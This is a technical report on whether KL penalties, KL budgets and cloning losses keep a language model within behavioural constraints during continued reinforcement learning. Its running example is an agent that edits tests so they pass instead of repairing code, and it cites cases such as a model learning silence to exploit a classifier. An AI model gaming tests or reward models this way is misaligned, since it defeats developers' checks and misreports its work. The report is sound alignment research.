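# Whether regularisation toward a reference policy preserves constraints under continued reinforcement learning

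## What is a reference policy, and when has a constraint survived training?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called the agent, by scoring its actions. At each step, the agent observes a state and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and its environment moves to the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and it usually assigns a probability to each possible action. An episode is a run from a starting state to a stopping point. Training changes the policy so that later episodes earn more reward. When the agent is a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is usually one complete answer to a prompt.

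The true reward measures what designers care about, such as whether a summary is accurate and useful, but they can seldom compute it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual workaround for language models. A separate network, the reward model, learns from records of which answers people preferred, and its score serves as the proxy reward. The language model is then trained to maximise this proxy. Where the proxy and the true reward differ, an agent can gain proxy reward without raising true reward, or while lowering it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

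A common precaution is to keep the agent close to a reference policy, meaning one whose behaviour people already know. The reference policy is often based on a trusted policy, meaning the real demonstrators, usually people, whose conduct is acceptable in some stated respect. It may only approximate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, require only that these demonstrators avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. Whether staying close to the reference policy preserves a specific limit on behaviour depends a good deal on what "close" and "limit" mean, and people use both words loosely.

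### Where the reference comes from

The simplest way to get a reference policy is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised training to teach a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions from recorded examples. When there are few states and actions, the probabilities can be calculated from counts. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives the cloned probability of an action in a state as the number of times the expert chose it there plus one, divided by the number of visits to that state plus the number of available actions. The added one comes from a regulariser and gives every available action a nonzero probability, even if the expert never chose it.

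Suppose a programmer has faced failing tests 9,998 times. Each time, the programmer could have edited the tests to make them pass but repaired the code instead. A clone trained to imitate the programmer still gives editing the tests a probability of 1/10,000. It has learned the habit of repairing the code, but its data never included the rule against editing the tests.

This report's running example is an agent whose reference policy takes a forbidden action with probability 0.0001. That action earns 1 more unit of proxy reward than any other. An agent that maximises only proxy reward will take it every time, so any restraint must come from the reference policy or some other part of the training.

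A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning, then trains it on instructions paired with good answers, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the resulting model as the initial policy for RL. RL follows, with a penalty for moving away from that supervised model, which serves as the reference. An earlier checkpoint from the RL run can also be the reference, as Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer, or a customer with a narrow task in mind, may later fine-tune the model further, and neither has to keep the old reference or use any penalty.

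The practice predates today's chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) worked with small recurrent networks that composed melodies and proposed molecules. They based the reward for melodies on rules of music theory, but did not believe it captured what makes a tune good. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network as it stood after learning from data, and penalised the RL-trained network for diverging from that copy. They took this method from KL control, a branch of control theory. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, using a reward model trained on human choices among four candidate texts.

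### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of how much likelier each outcome is under P than under Q, on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. In practice trainers estimate it by sampling text from the agent and averaging the gap between the log-probabilities that the agent and the reference give to the sampled tokens.

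Take the running example and an agent that has come to edit the tests half the time. Then

KL(agent||reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.0001) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.9999) ≈ 4.26 − 0.35 = 3.91 nats.

If the average runs over the reference's behaviour instead, the KL divergence is about 0.69 nats. The order matters because the reference almost never edits tests, so it rarely samples the action on which the two policies differ. RL penalties normally use KL(agent||reference), which is appealing for safety because making a very rare action common incurs a large penalty. Cohen and colleagues point out that measures based on the plain difference between two probabilities can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more common. For example, an agent that edits the tests 1 per cent of the time does so a hundred times as often as the reference, but the two policies differ by less than 0.01 in the probability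 of either action.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Lambert shows that minimising its loss is the same as minimising KL(data||agent), which averages over the demonstrator's recorded behaviour. This penalises an agent for failing to do what the demonstrator does, but is much more lenient about actions the demonstrator would never take, provided their total probability is small.

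### Penalty, update limit, budget

Three different devices go by names like "KL constraint" or "KL regularisation", and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

A KL penalty is a term subtracted from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained on r(x,y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ), where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the agent, ρ the fixed reference and β a coefficient that sets the penalty's strength. On average, the subtracted term equals β times KL(agent||reference). They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied, to keep the agent within the range of texts on which the reward model is valid and, in their style tasks, to keep the writing coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge.

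Moving from the reference to editing tests half the time gains about 0.5 units of proxy reward and incurs a penalty of 3.91β. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.39, so the move raises the agent's total; with β at 1 it lowers it. An exact formula, which reweights the reference by the exponential of the reward, gives how far the agent will go for a given β. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2 per cent at a time. The target was 10 nats for cheerful story continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones.

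An update limit restricts how far one update can move the policy. Trust-region methods use such a limit because the estimate that tells an RL algorithm how to improve a policy is reliable only near the current policy, as *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) explains. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most widely known variant, PPO. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability before the update, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. PPO then measures the next update against the new policy.

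Clipping does not anchor the agent to its starting policy. If the probability of editing the tests rose by a fifth at every update, it would go from 0.0001 to more than one half in 47 updates, each of them inside the clipping band. An update can also leave the band, because clipping removes the reward for going further but does not forbid it. Clipping did give Schulman and colleagues the stable learning they wanted. On seven simulated robotics tasks, it gave an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. That is a good reason to use PPO, but it is not evidence about forbidden actions. Many language-model runs add to the confusion by combining clipping with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they ran PPO on the penalised reward.

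A KL budget is a hard limit on divergence from the reference policy, however large the reward for exceeding it. Its effect depends on the period it covers. Cohen and colleagues analyse a budget for the agent's whole remaining lifetime, computed for whichever sequence of observations makes the divergence largest. For a policy that acts one step at a time, this lifetime divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An agent that repeatedly faces the test-editing choice and edits the tests 1 per cent of the time uses about 0.036 nats per decision. A budget of 0.05 nats per decision would allow this indefinitely, while a lifetime budget of 10 nats would run out after roughly 276 decisions. But the same 10 nats is enough to edit the tests once with certainty, which takes ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats.

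The device in use has changed with the kind of training. Lambert reports in his chapter that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still penalise divergence from a reference. Some recipes drop the penalty in RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether the answer is correct, and in the training of agents that use software tools over many turns. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, a set of course slides, that the recipe for the language model GLM-5 removes the penalty to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has no reference policy. Lambert and his collaborators on TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. These recipes instead limit drift from the policy that generated the training samples, which is similar to PPO's update limit.

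### What it would take for a constraint to survive

A constraint is a stated limit on behaviour, and here too one word covers several things.

The strictest kind of constraint requires that a policy never take a given action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) expresses this as a cost that must stay at or below a threshold at every step, with probability 1. If editing the tests has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0, the reference in the running example already violates the constraint, because it has a 63 per cent chance of editing the tests at least once over 10,000 independent decisions. Staying close to this reference can't preserve a constraint that the reference doesn't satisfy.

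A ceiling on expected harm is looser. It requires the total cost of an episode, averaged over episodes, to stay under a threshold. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates limits on accumulated cost with an electric car, whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what the battery holds. If the ceiling in the running example is 0.001 edits per decision, the reference is well below it, and an agent that edits the tests nine times as often would also meet it. Because the ceiling applies to an average, a policy can meet it even if a rare episode is very costly. Wachi and colleagues also describe a variant that limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode, which partly addresses this problem.

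KL most directly measures general resemblance to a demonstrator, and it singles out no particular action. An agent's divergence can come from a more cheerful tone or from editing tests. Ziegler and colleagues ran into an extreme case by accident. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model toward natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to produce nothing else, whatever the prompt. The text still resembled ordinary language, but its content was about as bad as it could be. The team was asleep during training and found out only when the run had finished.

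A claim that any of these constraints "survived" applies only to where and when it was checked. Checking is easiest on training prompts, where a ceiling holds if the measured average cost stays below it, and resemblance holds if the KL, which most teams log anyway, stays small. Even there, it is harder to establish that a behaviour never occurs, because samples can only bound its rate. It takes about 30,000 decisions without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.0001.

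Surviving on new prompts is a stricter requirement, because the penalty averages over the prompts used in training and contains no term for a prompt that never came up. A prohibition survives only if the action stays absent on the new prompts too. A ceiling may fail without any change in the agent, because the mix of prompts has shifted toward those on which the agent behaves worst. To test resemblance, one can compute the KL from the reference on the new prompts, but a small value is little evidence that the agent resembles the demonstrators if the reference was itself extrapolating on those prompts.

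A violation rate at one checkpoint doesn't establish the rate a thousand updates later, so surviving more steps means that the prohibition or ceiling also holds at later checkpoints. Resemblance has to be measured against a fixed policy, because if the trainers perform a reference reset, replacing the reference with a recent copy of the agent, the logged KL can stay small for the whole run while the distance from the original policy keeps growing.

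Removing the penalty is the hardest test, and the result depends on whether training stops at the same time. If it does, the policy and its behaviour on any given prompt stay the same. If training continues, all three kinds of constraint need other support, such as a reward that doesn't favour the violation or a filter that blocks the action. The agent in the running example has neither, so every further update that follows the proxy reward pushes it toward editing the tests.

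## How much change does a KL penalty or a cloning loss allow?

For a given prompt, reward and β, exactly one policy maximises reward minus β times KL(agent||reference). This policy has a simple formula, which can be used to calculate how often a perfectly trained agent would take a forbidden action. A similar calculation gives the highest rate of forbidden actions that a hard KL budget permits. A cloning loss does much less to prevent actions that the demonstrator never takes.

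### The policy that a KL penalty selects

Fix a prompt, and let ρ(y) be the reference's probability of answer y, π(y) the agent's probability and r(y) the reward. The agent maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ).

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, solves this by rewriting the whole expression as a single divergence. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and call the sum of the results Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one:

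π*(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

Rearranged, this gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/ρ(y) ) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π||π*). The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. This requires Z to be finite, which some heavy-tailed rewards prevent. Researchers call the change from ρ to π* exponential tilting, and how much of ρ it preserves depends entirely on β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward.

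In the running example, editing the tests earns 1 more than anything else, and the odds of editing start at 1 to 9,999. Tilting multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). At β = 1 that factor is 2.7, and the agent edits the tests about 0.03 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2 the factor is 148 and the rate is about 1.5 per cent. Halving β to 0.1 raises the factor to 22,026 and the rate to about 69 per cent. At β = 0.05 the agent edits the tests almost every time.

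GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, put the formula in a form that is handy for questions like this. For any two answers a and b,

ln( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = ln( ρ(a)/ρ(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β.

Because Z cancels, we can compare two answers without knowing anything about the others. The two are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in reference log-probabilities. In a toy problem with rewards of 0.75 and 1, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the preference should flip at β ≈ 0.132, and the optimal policy did flip between 0.15 and 0.10. For the test-editing agent, the flip occurs at β ≈ 0.109.

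Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a penalty is an awkward way to enforce a ceiling. To keep edits below 0.001 per decision, β must be at least 0.43 when editing earns an extra 1, and at least 1.3 when it earns an extra 3. To set β, the trainer would have to know in advance the largest advantage that any violation could bring. Cohen and colleagues had this problem when they fine-tuned a language model with a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the agent never started to improve.

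By the same formula, if two answers earn the same reward, tilting preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy, for every β. So if repairing the code always works and earns as much as editing the tests, a perfectly trained agent edits the tests as rarely as the reference does, once in 10,000 decisions.

But edits to the tests can become more common even if their ratio to repairs stays constant. Suppose the reference repairs a hard bug 1 per cent of the time, edits the tests 0.01 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. A checker that only runs the tests gives a reward of 1 for a repair or an edit and 0 for a failure. Repairs stay 100 times as common as edits, but training moves nearly all the probability away from failures, and at β = 0.1 edits rise to just under 1 per cent. If the reference can't repair the bug at all, edits rise to 69 per cent, as before. The penalty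 therefore protects least on problems where the agent has no acceptable way to succeed.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a penalty that applies only to the distribution among correct answers, because the ordinary KL penalty also holds back improvements in accuracy. On the hard bug, this conditional penalty would be zero because edits keep the same share of passing answers, even though they become almost a hundred times as common among all answers.

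The formula describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives any policy's shortfall from the best achievable value of the objective as β times KL(π||π*). At β = 0.1, the test-editing agent can reach at most 0.116, and an agent that edits half the time gets 0.109. The incentive to go from 50 per cent to the optimal 69 per cent is therefore very small, and a run could end anywhere in between. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a chosen level.

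Tool use complicates the formula too, because an agent doesn't control what its tools return, whereas a model that only writes text controls every token of its answer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the formula for an agent's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states it passes through. If a tool succeeds half the time by pure chance and success earns 1, tilting whole trajectories at β = 0.1 would put success above 99.99 per cent, which no choice of actions can achieve. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, therefore assumes deterministic transitions wherever a proof adds up token-level terms along a single trajectory. Plain text generation meets that assumption, but tool use meets it only if the history fully determines each tool's output. With random tools, one has to tilt each decision separately, using each action's value averaged over the tool's possible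 outputs.

### Zero and nearly zero

If the reference gave the forbidden action a probability of exactly zero, the prohibition would hold. No finite reward could raise that probability, because zero times any finite factor is still zero. A hard KL budget would also preserve the prohibition, because a policy that took the action even once in a million decisions would have infinite KL from the reference. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to other distances because whatever is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL from it.

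Language models don't produce such zeros. The network's last step, the softmax, exponentiates each token's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite score is always positive, so every token has some probability, and so does every finite string of tokens. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models which generate text token by token typically have this property, called full support. Some sampling rules create real zeros by discarding the least likely tokens when the model is used, but they don't change the network's own probabilities.

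*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when the reference policy has full support, the optimum under a KL penalty does too, and presents this as protection against an agent that repeats a single output. The same result undermines a prohibition, because the forbidden action always keeps some probability that the reward can multiply. It also protects variety less than it appears to, since a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ counts as nonzero.

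Making the reference policy extremely confident can destabilise learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a reference whose average action achieved 60 per cent of the best performance, and shrank the spread of actions around that average. As the spread approached zero, the KL terms and training gradients exploded, learning became unstable, and returns fell or stayed low. A near-zero reference probability also penalises departures heavily whether they are forbidden or are useful actions that the demonstrations happened not to include.

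A designer who can detect the forbidden action has better options. In the running example, subtracting 2 from its reward changes its advantage from 1 to −1. At β = 0.1, the odds of editing then fall by a factor of 22,026 instead of rising by that factor, but they don't reach zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss a target distribution that gives zero probability to any text containing a curse word and keeps a chatbot's other texts in their original proportions. Discarding any sample with a curse word and drawing again produces exactly this distribution.

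Standard penalised RL cannot optimise for that target directly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains that a full-support model always gives some probability to the removed texts, so KL(agent||target) is infinite however good the model is. KL(target||agent) is finite and can be used for training, but the trained network will still curse occasionally, so reducing that probability to exactly zero requires the filter.

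### From a budget to a bound on one event

To turn a KL budget into a limit on one event, sort all behaviour into two outcomes, "edits the tests" and "does anything else". Merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. If the reference edits with probability p and the agent with probability q, a budget of K nats therefore requires

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ) ≤ K.

For p = 0.0001, a budget of 1 nat lets the agent edit the tests up to about 15.5 per cent of the time, and a budget of about 9.21 nats lets it edit them every time. K and p alone cannot give a tighter bound, because an agent can reach this one by raising the rate of edits and scaling down the probability of everything else in proportion, as the optimal agent in the running example does.

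Textbooks often use Pinsker's inequality instead. Under this inequality, the probabilities that two policies give to any event differ by at most the square root of K/2. The largest such difference is called the total variation distance. The table compares the two bounds for the running example.

| KL budget per decision (nats) | Highest possible rate of edits | Highest rate under Pinsker's bound |
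|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 22% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 71% |
| 2 | 28% | no limit |
| 5 | 62% | no limit |
| 9.21 | 100% | no limit |

Pinsker's bound is loose here because it doesn't account for how rare the event was under the reference. It gives nearly the same minimum KL for a rise from almost nothing to 7 per cent as for a rise from 45 to 52 per cent, although the first needs far more. To guarantee the ceiling of 0.001 edits per decision, the two-outcome formula gives a budget of about 0.0014 nats, while Pinsker's inequality gives one more than 800 times smaller. Pinsker's bound is still useful when the reference's rate is unknown, since it doesn't depend on that rate.

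When editing the tests earns an extra reward of 1, a KL budget of 1 nat and a KL penalty with β ≈ 0.133 lead to the same policy, which edits them 15.5 per cent of the time. If the extra reward rises to 10, the agent with the budget still edits the tests 15.5 per cent of the time, while the agent with the penalty almost always edits them. After having trouble with the fixed penalty, Cohen and colleagues built a network whose architecture keeps its KL divergence from the reference policy within a limit supplied as an input.

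#### Totals and averages

Training logs often report KL per token, and a small average can add up to a large total over a long answer. A 1,000-token answer that averages 0.01 nats per token has a total KL of 10 nats, which is enough to make one edit to the tests certain even if the policy matches the reference exactly on every other token.

The two-outcome bound also applies to whole episodes. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the reference in the running example has a 9.5 per cent chance of editing the tests at least once. A total KL budget of 1 nat lets that chance rise to about 68 per cent, even though the budget averages only 0.001 nats per decision.

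Tilting the distribution over whole answers requires a penalty on the KL summed over tokens. If the trainer divides that sum by the answer's length, a nominal β of 0.1 on a 1,000-token answer is equivalent to a β of 0.0001 on the summed KL, which is a very weak penalty when the reward arrives once per answer.

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a total KL budget of 20 nats per episode was enough for an agent to learn to say nothing. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when an automated classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. The student was an unmodified copy of the language model Mixtral, which also served as the reference, and a conversation ended at 256 tokens. When the agent said nothing, the student also said nothing, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward.

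Silence was unlikely at first, so the agent used much of its KL budget on the opening exchanges. Once the transcript showed a silent teacher, the reference policy predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little KL. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. The researchers also lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, which lowered the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers advise practitioners to consider total KL rather than the per-token average, and the arithmetic above supports this advice.

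### When the average runs over the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning minimises KL(demonstrator||agent). Suppose the programmer in the running example never edits the tests. An agent that copies the programmer 99 per cent of the time and edits the tests the other 1 per cent has a cloning divergence of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. KL(agent||demonstrator) is infinite for the same two policies, because the agent sometimes does what the programmer never does. More generally, if the cloning divergence is K nats per decision, the probability of an action the demonstrator never takes can be as high as 1 − exp(−K), which is 63 per cent for 1 nat.

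Cloning can still enforce a constraint closely when it is the only training objective. Over the 9,998 recorded decisions, 0.01 nats each adds up to about 100 nats of evidence against the 1 per cent agent, and the loss pushes the rate down to around one over the number of examples. The constraint is at risk when a reward favours breaking it.

Developers do combine the two. Lambert describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, with an extra term that rewarded it for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to repair declines in performance on standard language tasks. If a trainer adds a cloning loss with weight 0.1 to the reward in the running example, the best policy edits the tests 90 per cent of the time. Each further reduction in the copied behaviour increases the loss by more than the last, but the loss becomes severe only as the agent stops copying the programmer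 altogether.

A penalty on KL(reference||agent), often called forward KL, behaves in much the same way. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is βρ(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, a forward penalty with β = 0.2 allows edits about 80 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent for the usual reverse penalty. At β = 1 the figures are 1 per cent and 0.03 per cent. With a forward penalty, the optimum can even include an answer that has zero probability under the reference, if that answer has the highest reward.

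A team may be using the forward KL penalty without knowing it. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason, may have estimated forward KL when its designers intended reverse KL.

The forward KL penalty is useful for other purposes. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with reverse KL left a model with one style of solution, while forward KL kept several. It also likens the forward penalty to making the model rehearse a fixed set of its old answers. Rehearsal is good at preserving what the reference does, but it does very little to preserve a prohibition, which concerns something the reference never or hardly ever does.

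A cloning loss also measures errors only at states that appear in the demonstrations, and changing its weight does not fix this. If the programmer never worked with a broken test runner, an agent could delete the entire test suite whenever it met one, and its cloning loss would be the same. A reverse KL penalty does at least compare the two policies at whatever states the agent reaches during training. If a state is unfamiliar to the reference policy, though, the penalty compares the agent with behaviour that the reference has only extrapolated from its own training data.

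The reference policy may already include the forbidden action. Staying close to it also doesn't guarantee staying close to the trusted policy, because KL divergences do not add up the way distances do. Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that KL(agent||trusted) can be infinite even when the agent and the trusted policy are both very close to the reference. For example, if the trusted policy never takes some action, and the agent and the reference both take it 0.5 per cent of the time, then KL(agent||reference) is zero and KL(trusted||reference) is about 0.005 nats, but KL(agent||trusted) is infinite.

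### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilting formula as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits new evidence, then renormalises to get the posterior. In the tilting formula, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) measures how well y fits the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Penalised RL approximates that posterior with a neural network, a kind of approximation statisticians call variational inference.

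On this reading, the prior odds against editing the tests are 9,999 to 1. At β = 0.1, the reward is evidence that multiplies the odds of editing by 22,026, so the posterior odds are about 2.2 to 1 in favour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also describes β this way, saying that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

This interpretation explains why the objective needs the penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also distinguish between failing because the target is wrong and failing because the policy approximates the right target badly. An agent that edits the tests 69 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 has the wrong target. It already matches that target exactly,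 so more training or a better optimiser would not help.

But the analogy to inference shouldn't give us too much confidence in the result. In ordinary inference, a model of how the evidence arose determines how strong the evidence is. Here the trainer sets that strength by choosing β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on such choices. If the proxy reward is higher for editing the tests, that higher reward counts as evidence like any other.

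Korbak and colleagues credited the penalty with keeping a model's outputs fluent and varied. GX-Chen and colleagues accept the formula but dispute how much variety it leaves at commonly used settings. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), concludes that low β and equal rewards for all correct answers each tend to make the optimum concentrate on one high-reward region. When rewards are equal, this happens because the correct answer most likely under the reference stays ahead of the others by the same ratio. The result is about the optimum, so it holds for any training algorithm and for both forward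 and reverse KL.

A prohibition is most at risk when β is low. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of less than 0.01 is enough to overturn the reference's 10,000-to-1 preference for repairing the code, and reward models routinely make errors of that size. A trainer could apply a KL penalty throughout such a run and still end up with a policy determined almost entirely by the reward.

The proposed remedies for lost variety can make this worse. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of every answer that scores above a threshold by just enough to make it as likely as a good answer that the reference already favours. If repairs and edits both pass the checker and clear the threshold, then at β = 0.1 the edit gets a bonus of about 0.92 for being rare, and the target becomes half repairs and half edits. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes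 the collapse to maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts, and instead divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. Without a KL term, this would also make equally rewarded repairs and edits equally common. Both methods work as intended when every high-scoring answer is acceptable. When some are not, the low probability the reference gives them may be the only thing keeping them rare, and both methods are designed to cancel its effect.

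## Does the penalty hold when the reward is wrong?

So far the reward has been wrong by a known amount, giving 1 too much for editing the tests. Designers of real systems don't know where their reward model is wrong, or by how much. They add a KL penalty hoping that the errors stay small near the reference policy, whose answers resemble the reward model's training data. Checking this requires a true reward that takes little enough compute to evaluate throughout training.

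### Gold reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

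One method of optimisation was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set that policy's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted the gold score R were

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d)

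best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. On both curves the gold score climbs, peaks and then declines, while the proxy score keeps rising. The gains can disappear completely. By these formulas, the RL agent is back at its initial gold score at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, and best-of-n is back there at 4 times.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula is less trustworthy very close to the initial policy, where a strong penalty would hold the agent, because it gives the curve an infinite slope there.

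Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify a KL budget only about 2.3 nats larger.

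### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of several strengths. At any given KL, the penalised agents had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one. We would expect this from the tilting formula, because the optimum under a penalty has the highest proxy reward available at its KL. But the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which the researchers likened to stopping the run early.

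They warned that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. The result also concerns an average. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that an agent with more proxy reward at the same KL must have learned a different policy. Two policies with equal gold scores could therefore take a forbidden action at very different rates, and this experiment didn't measure those rates.

A later experiment found that a KL penalty had a benefit beyond early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. A 3-billion-parameter model beat the dataset's answers 52.8 per cent of the time when trained with the penalty and 44.2 per cent without it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the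 rates were 27.6 and 21.7 per cent. The choice of algorithm may explain the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. They used PPO, whose clipping limits each update and so already slows drift from the initial policy, whereas Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of samples, so clipping had no effect.

Even where the penalty helped, KL distance was a poor predictor of where the reward was reliable. The best result in that experiment, 59.2 per cent, came from a model trained with a penalty on large gradients instead of a KL penalty. The gradient penalty favours policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly compares KL penalties with a method that keeps the policy to outputs like those in the reward model's training data. Under KL penalties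 of various strengths, gold reward rose consistently only near the initial policy, while the other method avoided over-optimisation at larger KL distances.

An agent's policy can move far from the reference policy in some directions before the reward becomes wrong, but hardly at all in others. Cohen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reference policy, because it is only an imitation of the people whose behaviour is acceptable.

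### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how bad a policy can be when its KL divergence from the reference is tiny and the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. The distribution of a random variable U is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, Pr(U > t) eventually exceeds any exponentially shrinking function e^(−ct), however small the positive constant c. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Insurance losses and stock-market returns are often heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

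Theorem 1 says that if Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P with

mean(P) > M and KL(P||Q) < ε.

Suppose that Pr(X > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1. Values over one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹², and their average is two million. Now raise their total probability to 0.00001 and scale everything else down to make room. The mean rises by 0.00001 × 2,000,000, or about 20. The cost, from the two-outcome formula, is

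0.00001 × ln(0.00001 / 10⁻¹²) − 0.00001 ≈ 0.00015 nats.

Moving a probability of 10⁻⁸ onto values even further out, above one billion, also raises the mean by about 20, but with nearly 700 times less KL divergence. The general proof works the same way. It gives values above t a total probability of c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/Pr(X > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

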